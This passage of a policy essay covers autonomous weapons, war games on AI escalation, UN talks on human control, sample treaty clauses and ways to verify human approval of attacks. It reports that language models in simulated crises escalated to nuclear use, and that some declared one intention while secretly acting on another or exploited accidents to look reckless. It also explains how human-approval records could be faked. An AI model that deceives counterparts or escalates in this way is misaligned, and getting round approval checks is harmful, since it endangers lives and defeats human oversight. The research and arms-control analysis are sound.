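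A government may therefore want to automate even when it has plenty of time to decide. A speed limit would not remove that motive, because a machine that must wait an hour before retaliating is still a credible threat. Requiring a human to approve retaliation would remove the threat, so a government that relies on the threat has a reason to refuse that requirement.

Switching weapons to full autonomy may also send a weaker signal than intended. When Japan and the United States did this with their missile defences in RAND's game, China did nothing. In a real crisis, the other side might not know that the setting had changed.

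### When players know less about a rival's AI

In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested whether uncertainty about a rival's AI makes people more aggressive. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups and told only one group about the rival's AI capabilities. They scripted the rival's moves to grow more aggressive in each of three rounds.

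In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The difference between the two groups' choices was not statistically significant, and more than 60% of the players in each group combined different kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. CSIS concluded that these results contradict the view that AI inherently escalates crises.

The result is too weak to support that conclusion. If the true rates of choosing a military response were 60% in one group and 30% in the other, a standard test with about 15 players per group would miss the difference more than half the time. In addition, the exercise varied what players knew about the rival's AI, but the players still made every decision themselves, at human speed.

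The players' discussions are more useful. Those who did not know how much AI the rival had wanted more diplomatic contact and thought that a shared understanding of each side's systems would make the crisis safer. Players in the other group worried that the rival's automated warning system might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack. CSIS also thought it unlikely that any senior leader would hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis, although some of Schneider and colleagues' teams came close to doing so.

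### Language models and the last turn

Researchers can run far more war games with language models than with people. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models in charge of simulated countries for a 14-day crisis. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five were prone to sudden escalation, and the one without training on human feedback escalated most. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues put human experts and language models through the same simulated US–China crisis, and the models were significantly more aggressive. That study did not compare fast decisions with slow ones.

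Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns, between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by newer models. Each model led a nuclear-armed country. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

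Twelve of the games had a deadline and nine did not. The median of GPT-5.2's highest scores in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. Claude's median peak stayed at about 850, but it won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six with one.

A deadline in Payne's study meant a final turn, not less time for the models to think, so the result is weaker evidence that time pressure causes escalation than it seems. A model that was behind on the last turn would lose if it waited, so it risked little by making a desperate gamble. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a government fighting for its survival, and acknowledges that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

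The finding is still relevant to agreements because any rule that sets a known deadline for acting may encourage a rush, as critics of stock-market halts fear. A ceasefire that gives both sides until midnight sets such a deadline, though a minimum delay need not.

Payne's games also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and only the model that had made the move was told it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had pushed a lesser action to the top of the scale. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents, for example by using them to appear reckless. If governments did the same, explanations sent over an alert channel would be even harder to believe.

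At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model made a concession, even when it was losing. The 95% figure is not directly comparable with the 9% of Schneider and colleagues' teams that used nuclear weapons, because the rules were very different. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory, so a restrained player tended to lose to a bolder one. Mutual restraint was still possible under these rules, at least between two cautious players. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

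### The models or the rules?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) questioned whether the models caused the escalation. At Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms.

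They ran each version only a few times, and their setup differed from Payne's in two ways. Players in the first two versions had no assigned goal, and players in all three could describe their own moves instead of picking from a menu. They say they don't know which difference mattered, and they propose running a few hundred games with one model, changing the goals and the menu separately.

Repeating a game thousands of times would measure precisely how one model behaves under one set of rules, including any bias the model brings to every game, but it would not make the game realistic. The models also have nothing to lose, and Payne suggests they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Human players don't risk their lives either, but they have to face their colleagues. One player in a study by Schneider and colleagues reported being "overruled and impeached as head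 of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

### No test of a mutual limit

None of these studies tested a mutual limit on tempo, and none varied how long people had to make a decision.

| Study | Who decided | What differed between games | Did the rival respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2020 | Human players, with AI in the scenario | Nothing (one game) | Yes |
| Schneider and colleagues, 2023 | 115 human teams | Cyber weapons and weaknesses | No |
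| CSIS, 2023 | 29 human players | Knowledge of the rival's AI | Scripted moves only |
| Payne, 2026 | Three language models | Opponents, scenarios and deadlines | Yes |
| League and Dawson, 2026 | Language models | Weapons and one side's goal | Yes |

RAND's *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* put remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles into simulated ground battles. It looked at how well they fought, not whether the fighting spread.

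The evidence for the first premise, that faster automated decisions make escalation more likely, therefore comes mostly from RAND's single game and the theory behind it. The second premise has somewhat better support, although the teams that gave up control were worried about their communications rather than time pressure.

A direct test would put two live teams in a crisis, give each some automated weapons and, in half the games, require both to wait before firing. If the wait cut the share of games ending in war from 40% to 20%, researchers would need about 80 games with the wait and 80 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With two teams of five in each game, that is 1,600 people, almost three times as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited over two years.

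Researchers could first use language models to narrow down the possible rules for delaying decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives a model nine fixed rounds of a worsening crisis and asks it to decide only the tenth, so that only the language of the instructions changes between runs. Researchers could use the same method to vary a required delay instead. Human teams could then test the most promising rules in games where either side could secretly switch off its own delay. Researchers would need that option to test whether rivals would keep an agreement to wait, as well as whether waiting helps.

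## Writing a human checkpoint or speed limit into the text of an agreement

Rival governments that agreed to delay automated decisions would have to define the delay in words that both sides read the same way, and that neither could satisfy while carrying on as before. The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons are the longest attempt to do this for human control. They have gone on for more than a decade, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The talks take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members, now 128 countries, gave an expert group until 2026 to draft the elements of a possible agreement by consensus.

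### From the December draft to the September report

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person set its target parameters beforehand. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures states should take to provide it. For example, a human should assess the legal obligations, and the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly by itself.

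The draft's closest measure to a speed limit is that states should restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" in an operation. For example, an officer might let a drone attack only radars, inside a ten-kilometre square, for two hours and at most three times. But the draft sets no ceilings, so another officer could authorise 500 attacks on any military vehicle in a province over a month. All four limits affect how much a machine does before a person decides again, but none requires the person to spend any time on that decision.

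The experts had agreed on this wording only provisionally, and it changed during 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objected to one change. Earlier drafts had limited the targets of autonomous weapons to things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, but the July draft dropped this limit. The ICRC wanted it back because a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time a machine attacks it.

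The ICRC's limit would protect civilians but do little to prevent a flash war, because it would still allow autonomous attacks on warships, missiles and radars. Attacks on these targets are the most likely to start a war between major powers.

On 4 September 2026, the last day of the final session, American and Russian diplomats pushed through a series of deletions, the Washington Post reported, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks. One deleted passage required people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). According to Xinhua's account of the same report, other deletions removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that their users consider ethics. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

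The group adopted the weakened report by consensus, and Human Rights Watch still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). But losing the review requirement is a serious setback for a human checkpoint, because that passage came closest to putting a person between the machine's choice and the attack.

### What the Review Conference decided

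In November the treaty's members met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference, which could have started negotiations on a binding agreement. Support had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. Halfway through the conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 countries in favor of a binding instrument.

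*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the outcome. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the conference worked by consensus, so any country could block it. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. they were gone. The conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

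Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contained provisions similar to some of those deleted in September, including a role for human judgement in checking the systems. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September, Xinhua reported. While the United States is rewriting the directive, it has an obvious reason not to accept an international version of the old one.

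China has supported a ban on autonomous weapons in principle, but it defines them very narrowly. In a 2018 paper for the talks, it described the weapons in question as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few generals would want a weapon they couldn't switch off, so China would give up almost nothing by banning one. In 2022 China proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones that stay under human control, but states would still have to agree on what counts as control.

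Some countries fall between the two camps. Switzerland and Austria called the chair's draft of 3 September a minimum, while South Korea and Canada were ready to accept it as it stood, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session. Turkey was prepared to join the consensus but opposed using the group's work as the basis for a treaty.

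Supporters could negotiate a treaty in another forum without the countries that object, as others did for landmines in 1997. Such a treaty might add to the stigma against autonomous weapons, and companies in its member countries might stop supplying parts. But it would not bind American and Russian forces, whose machines are among the most likely to encounter a rival's. Supporters would also find it harder to turn the public against a software setting than against a landmine.

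### Why "human control" is hard to define

Suppose an officer marks a valley on a map at dawn and orders a drone to destroy any tanks it finds there before noon. The drone finds six and destroys them. The officer chose the place, the time and the kind of target, but the drone selected the individual tanks.

Turkey's statement to the September session would support calling this human control. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey did not accept that human control must be constant and direct at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the draft to allow autonomous functions within limits a person had already authorised. On this reading, an approval at dawn could cover everything the drone did until noon.

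At the same meeting, the chair drew a finer distinction about which weapons count as autonomous. A system is autonomous if the people planning an attack name only a category of target and the system decides which objects within it to attack, but not if the planners have identified a particular formation themselves. A drone sent to attack "any tanks in the valley" is therefore autonomous, while one sent to attack "those six tanks by the bridge" is not, even if both would destroy the same six tanks. The test is useful because it depends on what the person knew when giving the order. However, it determines only which weapons the rules cover and does not forbid the order about the valley.

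The chair also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A warship's missile defences would fall under it if they can fire automatically, even when the crew fires them by hand. If the definition depended on intent, a navy could exempt a weapon by describing its automatic mode as secondary.

Requiring approval for each target does not solve the problem either. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, who have proposed ways to verify limits on autonomous weapons, ask whether an operator who says "Go" to the only target a machine suggests has really selected it. Being able to refuse is some safeguard, but the machine searched the area, discarded the alternatives and determined what the operator saw, so the operator may know nothing about the target except that the machine recommends it.

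An agreement could require the machine to offer several targets, but programmers could easily add absurd ones beside the one they expected the operator to choose. The agreement could instead require operators to reject some recommendations. But an operator who approves 499 out of 500 may be careless or using a very good machine, and no one can tell which from the approval rate alone.

A better test of a human checkpoint is whether the operator could have discovered that the machine's recommendation was wrong. The operator would need evidence from outside the machine's analysis, enough time to look at it, and permission to refuse. Stanislav Petrov had all three in 1983: he could call the radar stations, he had a few minutes, and his superiors listened to him. Time is by far the easiest of these to put in a treaty because it can be specified in seconds or minutes.

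Like Bessent's phrase about human involvement, "context-appropriate" control is vague enough for a country to accept without changing any of its weapons. There is also a legal reason for the disagreement. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, the chair moved human control from the draft's section on existing law to its section on rules specific to autonomous weapons. If human control is already law, Russia and the United States must respect it whatever they sign, but they can refuse it if it is a new rule.

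### Clauses with a number in them

Negotiators could avoid defining control and limit something they can count. Four clauses seem the most practical:

| Clause | Unit | Evidence needed | Easiest evasion | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time between recommendation and approval | Seconds per target | The time of each step | Recommend everything hours early, so the wait is already over | Moving targets escape |
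| Limit on each person's approvals | Approvals per hour | Who approved each attack, and when | Let several people's accounts approve for one person | More trained staff, or fewer attacks |
| Limit on engagements per approval | Targets attacked | A match between every attack and an approval | Call a whole convoy one target | Swarms lose much of their value |
| Maximum operation without renewed approval | Minutes | Times of approvals and of the weapon's activity | Renew automatically | A weapon cut off by jamming must stop |

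No single clause limits both parts of decision tempo, the speed of reaction and the number of attacks. A minimum waiting time slows the reaction to an event, such as a shot from a rival's drone, but it barely limits the number of attacks because the waiting periods for hundreds of targets can run at the same time.

The number of attacks depends on the next two clauses together. If *P* people are on duty, each may give *A* approvals an hour and each approval covers *E* targets, a force can attack at most

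*P* × *A* × *E* targets an hour.

If 20 people can each give ten approvals an hour, and each approval covers one target, they can approve at most 200 targets an hour. If one approval can cover a swarm's attack on 50 targets, the maximum rises to 10,000, although every operator still obeys the limit of ten approvals. The chair's example of a "particular formation" shows how easily this could happen, since a large formation can count as a single choice.

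A limit on people's approvals also doesn't limit *P*, the number of approvers. A rich country can hire more of them, while a small one may have to attack less. The rule would then be more like a tax on attacks than a speed limit, and the poorer side would probably object.

The minimum time limits military operations more directly, because a target can escape during the wait. Suppose a mobile missile launcher stops for five minutes to fire and then drives away. If approval takes at least two minutes and the weapon needs one minute to arrive, the operator has only two minutes to spare. If the required wait is five minutes, the launcher always escapes. Commanders would accept a long wait much more readily for bridges and bunkers than for launchers.

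Limiting how long a weapon can operate without renewed approval would cover the order about the valley. With a 30-minute limit, the officer would have to review the order about a dozen times between dawn and noon. But an enemy who could jam the drone's communications for half an hour could disable it without firing a shot. Armed forces want autonomy partly so that weapons keep working when jammed, so this clause would be among the hardest for them to accept.

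The minimum time is the most useful clause for a flash war because it slows the reply to a mistaken shot, and a rival can time that reply from outside, as with the drone boats. Limits on approvals are nearly impossible to check from outside, so they would depend on tamper-proof records of who approved what.

### A thousand targets in a day

The American and Israeli campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 gives an idea of how many targeting decisions such clauses would have to cover. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, The Washington Post reported that American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day.

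Processing 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds on average. The average time available to review each target is 86 seconds multiplied by the number of people on duty. One person working without a break would have 86 seconds per target, ten people working in parallel would have about 14 minutes, and 50 would have 72 minutes.

If a rule guaranteed ten minutes of review for each target, 1,000 targets would take 167 hours of work. Seven people on duty around the clock could do that in a day, which would require about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If every target needed an hour, the force would need 42 people on duty and about 125 in all. Either staff would be small for a major air campaign, so a limit on each person's approvals might hardly have slowed this one.

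Approvals can also come much faster than the daily average. If 400 of the 1,000 approvals came in the first two hours, one would arrive every 18 seconds, and ten people sharing the work would have three minutes for each. A clause that limited only the number of approvals per day would allow this, so the limit should apply to any 60-minute period.

The reports do not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target or how many people approved the attacks. Identifying a target is a different step from approving an attack on it, and staff may have reviewed many of the targets before the war began. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that could be true whether the review takes ten seconds or two hours.

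More review time might not have prevented the campaign's worst known error, a strike on a school in Minab that killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. An approver could spend an hour on an old description of a building and still not learn that it is now a school. If someone did give a warning and was ignored, that person lacked the authority to stop the strike.

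### The exemption for incoming missiles

Almost any realistic agreement would exempt defences against incoming missiles. A missile that appears 27 kilometres away arrives in 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, or 30 seconds at 900 metres per second. A ship that had to wait two minutes for approval would be hit in both cases. Turkey expressly included self-protection among the autonomous functions it thought the September draft allowed.

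The exemption does little harm to an agreement as long as it covers only shooting down missiles. Destroying a missile in flight kills nobody, so it gives the attacker no new reason to shoot back. The exemption can even slow a crisis, because a captain who trusts the ship's defences has less reason to fire first.

The word "missile" causes trouble because an attack drone that crashes into its target is a kind of missile, but it can look much like a patrol drone until its last few seconds. If the exemption covers all approaching drones, two patrol drones in a strait can each treat the other as an incoming weapon and fire. Both sides would be complying with the agreement, even though this is the flash war it was supposed to prevent.

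The exemption could also expand to cover attacks on whoever launched the missile. A navy can argue that the best defence against a second missile is to sink the ship that fired the first. An air force might add that the safest moment to destroy a launcher is before it fires. Each step sounds defensive, but together they would allow a machine to attack crewed ships and foreign territory without human approval. Neither Lima's sentence on nuclear weapons nor a rule limited to "major military actions" would prevent this.

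Exempting equipment instead of actions would be just as risky. Some interceptors can attack other targets; the American SM-6, for example, can hit ships as well as aircraft and missiles. If the treaty exempted "missile-defence systems", a country could use one to attack a fleet under that exemption.

Even under a narrow exemption, an automated system can kill people by mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen. Because the aircraft were friendly, the allies could work out together what had happened. If an automated battery made the same mistake with a Chinese or Russian jet, that country's government would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

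### A sample clause

The following six sentences combine the measurable limits with an exemption for missile defence. The numbers are illustrative.

> 1. No party shall attack a target with an autonomous weapon until a person has approved an attack on that target.

This sentence rules out the order "destroy any tanks in the valley". It needs the chair's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is based on what the weapon can do. Otherwise a party will argue that a weapon with a human approver is not autonomous and that the clause doesn't apply. It also needs to define "target", which could reasonably mean a single vehicle, vessel, aircraft or building, although a building may contain 300 people. Under this wording, a person who says "Go" to the machine's only suggestion has still given approval.

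> 2. The person shall wait at least two minutes after the system displays the target and the evidence for attacking it.

A two-minute wait before an attack is long enough to telephone another unit, but not to find out whether a building has become a school. A party could also evade the wait by displaying every foreign ship in the region each morning, then claiming that the two minutes had already passed for any ship it attacked later that day. To prevent this, the wait should restart whenever the target moves significantly or the system receives new evidence about it. That would make some moving targets impossible to attack, so negotiators would have to define how much movement is significant.

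> 3. No person shall approve attacks on more than ten targets in any period of 60 minutes.

A limit of ten targets an hour for each operator allows an average of six minutes per target, but the clause does not guarantee that much time. The system could display ten targets at noon, and the operator could approve them all by 12:02, after an average of 12 seconds on each. The clause would work better if the system had to display one target at a time. Even then, it would allow 1,000 attacks in a day with only five people on duty at any time.

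> 4. An approval expires after 30 minutes.

Without this sentence, a party could collect approvals in peacetime and use them all in the first minute of a war. Thirty minutes is too short for some weapons, since a slow drone may need hours to reach its target. The approval could instead expire 30 minutes before impact unless someone renews it, but then an enemy could protect the target by jamming the renewal. The drafters have to either allow older approvals or accept that jamming can stop an attack.

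> 5. These limits do not apply to shots at an uncrewed weapon that would otherwise hit the defending force within one minute.

A time limit is better than a distance limit here because it adjusts to speed. One minute is 54 kilometres for a missile at 900 metres per second, but 3 kilometres for a drone at 50 metres per second. However, the defender's own software makes the prediction, and a rival cannot check it before the shot. If the software is wrong, the defender could still destroy a harmless drone, or a crewed aircraft mistaken for a missile. One minute may also be too short against a large attack, so navies would ask for longer, and every added minute would bring more passing drones within the exemption.

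> 6. The exemption never covers shots at the ship, aircraft or ground unit that launched the weapon.

This sentence does the most to prevent a flash war, and a navy would find it the hardest to obey. Suppose an enemy ship can launch a missile every 20 seconds. While the defending crew waits two minutes for permission to return fire, the enemy can launch six more. The defender's government would probably demand an exception that lets its crew fire without waiting at a ship that keeps firing. If it got one, two automated ships could again sink each other after a single mistaken shot, because each would soon see the other firing repeatedly.

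## Checking afterwards that a human made the decision

An agreement could require a person to wait two minutes before approving any attack, but a rival would want evidence that a person was making the decisions. Inspecting the weapon beforehand won't provide that evidence. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) called it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option. The same drone can need an operator's command one day and choose its own targets the next, because the difference may be a single setting. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) pointed out that if armed forces did let a rival inspect their code, even well-documented software is hard to read, and a government could obscure it on purpose.

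Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking each use of force after it happens. Inspectors would look for evidence that a person ordered a particular drone attack, whether or not the drone could have attacked on its own.

### The glass box

In this scheme, every operator works at a console registered with an international inspectorate. When the operator orders an attack, the console saves the video and data on the screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the command itself, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The codes could be stored in physical keys, and the weapon would not work without them. The operator's own government keeps this record.

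A device attached to the console then computes a hash of the record, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the record even slightly. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. Nobody can reconstruct a long record from its hash, or in practice create a different record with the same hash.

The device stores the hash with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier". They call the device a glass box, because its hardware and software would be open for anyone to study.

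The drone carries a glass box too, which records the time whenever the drone fires and stores a hash of the drone's own data. Right after the shot, the console sends its identifier to the drone's box to show that the two were in contact.

Inspectors visit periodically to copy the identifiers and check that the boxes work. If another country complains about an attack, the inspectorate asks the government for the full record and computes the hash again. A match means the record has not changed since the attack. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that the inspectorate should wait to ask for the record until it no longer matters to the fighting. That might take months, but probably not much more than a year.

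The hashes would be gibberish to a thief who stole the inspectorate's database, but the recorded times would show when and how often a force had attacked. Gubrud and Altmann were therefore too optimistic when they wrote that the thief would learn nothing useful. Inspectors could also use the times to check a limit on each console's approvals per hour without opening any records.

### One shot, two time stamps

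Suppose a drone boat sinks a foreign patrol vessel, and inspectors compare the times in the two glass boxes:

| Command at the console | Shot from the boat | What the times show |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:20.0 | 14:03:21.2 | The command came before the shot |
| 14:03:20.0 | 14:03:18.5 | The boat fired first, so the command cannot have caused the shot |
| None | 14:03:18.5 | The boat fired without a command from a registered console |

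The comparison depends on accurate clocks. In the first row, the command came 1.2 seconds before the shot. If the two clocks could differ by two seconds, inspectors could not tell which came first.

If the operator's screen labelled the vessel "unidentified" and the navy changes the label to "missile boat" before handing over the record, the altered record will produce a different hash. The inspectors will know that the record has changed, but not how it changed or what it originally contained. A guilty government could lose or alter a record and blame a damaged disk, so the agreement would have to treat any missing or altered record as a breach.

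A third time stamp could verify a minimum delay. If the console displays the target at 14:01:10 and the operator approves the attack at 14:03:20, the operator has waited 130 seconds, which satisfies a two-minute minimum. Gubrud and Altmann's record would have to start earlier, because it covers only the moments just before the command.

### What a matching record proves

If the hash matches and the times are in the right order, inspectors know that a registered console sent a command before the weapon fired, but they can't be certain that a person gave it. Gubrud and Altmann accept that this is difficult to prove. An operator could leave the key in the console and let software issue the commands. The video of the operator's hands makes this harder to hide, but a government could now generate such a video by computer. The hash wouldn't reveal the deception, because it only protects a record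 from changes made after the glass box has sealed it.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes similar records for AI agents, lists other weaknesses. The system may not capture everything, a human approval may be unclear, or the software may do something different from what the person approved. The drone boat's operator, for example, might approve an attack on one vessel and the boat might hit another. The console's record would show no error, and only the boat's own data could reveal the mistake.

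The scheme also can't prove that the operator understood the decision, but the content of the record is some evidence of whether they did. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire if they don't have it. An inspector could see whether the screen showed a clear picture of the vessel or only a red square marked "hostile". Many records together would be better evidence than a single one. If an operator approved 200 attacks, each within three seconds of the machine's recommendation, they were probably approving whatever the machine recommended.

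The inspectorate could ask for records at random as well as after a complaint. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 attacks, 50 of them without a person's approval. If the inspectorate asks for 40 records at random, it has an 88% chance of getting at least one of those 50. Random requests also don't require anyone to make an accusation, which governments may be reluctant to do. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator, but nobody has ever carried one out, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

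### When the evidence is missing

The glass boxes cover only weapons that a government has registered. If an unregistered drone attacks, the inspectorate has no record to request and may not know which country to ask.

Lost communications are a less sinister problem. If an enemy jams the radio link just after the operator gives the command, the console's identifier may never reach the drone. The two boxes would still hold the times of the command and the shot, but inspectors could not prove that the console and the drone had been in contact. A stricter rule could forbid the drone to fire until it had received the identifier, but jamming could then stop it from firing.

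Many cheap drones blow up when they hit a target, which destroys any box on board. Altmann suggests that such a drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute both hashes. Inspectors would then have something to examine, but all of it would come from the control station, so they would lose the independent check that a second box provides.

A reported Ukrainian test had several of these problems. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, then searched for and attacked Russian soldiers without human input. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) records that the story became public only on 10 June 2026, when a Ukrainian drone developer told New Scientist about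 it.

Ukraine has not confirmed the test. The developer said human-piloted drones went to look afterwards and found "a couple" of dead soldiers, InternetUA reported. The developer's side concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. If the people who ran the test had to infer the result this way, a foreign inspector arriving months later would have had little hope of establishing it.

A government at war might refuse to cooperate. The New START inspections lapsed even though Russia and the United States were not at war with each other, and a country fighting for survival would have more to hide and less reason to worry about inspectors' reprimands.

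The scheme looks more useful after an isolated incident that both sides want to contain. A navy whose boat had fired by mistake could offer its records voluntarily. If an outside body already held the hashes, the navy could prove that it had not invented the records afterwards. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold hashes before any treaty exists, and that governments could send them over a secure link instead of waiting for an inspector. The records could support the navy's claim that no operator had ordered the shot, but they would not rule out that someone had programmed the boat to attack.

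### Chips that could refuse to fire

A glass box records a forbidden shot but does not prevent it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed hardware, known as flexHEG, that could both record violations and prevent them. It puts an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, and everything going in or out of the AI chip must pass through this second chip. The guarantee processor can produce a signed statement that the AI chip has followed a rule, without revealing what else the AI chip did. It can also block whatever breaks the rule. If somebody opens the enclosure, the device wipes the secret keys it uses to sign statements, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

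The designers mainly had data centres in mind, where the hardware could limit the computing power used to train a model. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also considered drones, and suggested that states might want to prove to each other that theirs require a human in the loop. For example, a guarantee processor might hold back the signal to fire until it had received an operator's signed approval and two minutes had passed. It would need a reliable clock, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists among the features such a processor should ideally have.

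If the hardware only records compliance, a government can stop providing the records at any time. Aarne and Petrie think such an arrangement could still last if both sides want it and each can respond in kind. Hardware that enforces a rule gives stronger assurance because it also restricts what the weapon can do in the future, but only while it remains in the weapon. Petrie and colleagues call it "a very difficult problem" to ensure that nobody can swap the chip for an unrestricted one during a conflict. The other side would also have to confirm that the chip controlled the gun or launcher, without learning too much about the rest of the drone.

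Armed forces would have another reason to refuse. A navy would worry that its rival had hidden a flaw in the hardware that could disable its boats in wartime. For countries that don't trust each other's designs, Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. That might be acceptable in a data centre, but in a warship it would let the rival's processor disable the weapon by giving the wrong answer.

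Neither the glass boxes nor the enforcing chips are ready for use. Gubrud and Altmann described their scheme as a "conceptual sketch". Eleven years later, Altmann wrote that engineers still had to develop and test the boxes, and researchers still had to study systematically how a government might cheat. Most of the parts are ordinary, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks and software for computing hashes is widely used. No one seems to have publicly tested the whole scheme.

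The enforcing chips need more basic research. The forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that an early flexHEG prototype worked in a demonstration in November 2024, the same month that the projects received about $4 million, but that the technology was not ready for deployment and no flexHEG project was still active. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) classes similar designs as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the chips and another four years for them to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in all. That estimate is for AI chips in general, and a version for weapons would probably take longer because its designers would also have to solve the problem of swapping.

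Ansari argues that such hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can later see that somebody has broken into it. Inspectors of civilian nuclear sites work to a similar standard. That standard suits a data centre, where a violation might take months to matter. Finding a broken seal on a drone that has already started a war is much less useful, although it might help establish who was responsible.

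### Inspections, exercises and captured drones

Inspectors have traditionally relied on things they can measure. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, they had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, so they measured the neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) uses this example as a contrast with AI, where no instrument can yet reveal in advance what a system will do.

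Inspectors who visit bases can still rule out human control of some drones. A drone with no cockpit and no radio link to an operator must be autonomous, as Gubrud noted, but one with a radio link may be autonomous too. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would have been much easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and missile mounts under the wings. But around 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, and few would give them up.

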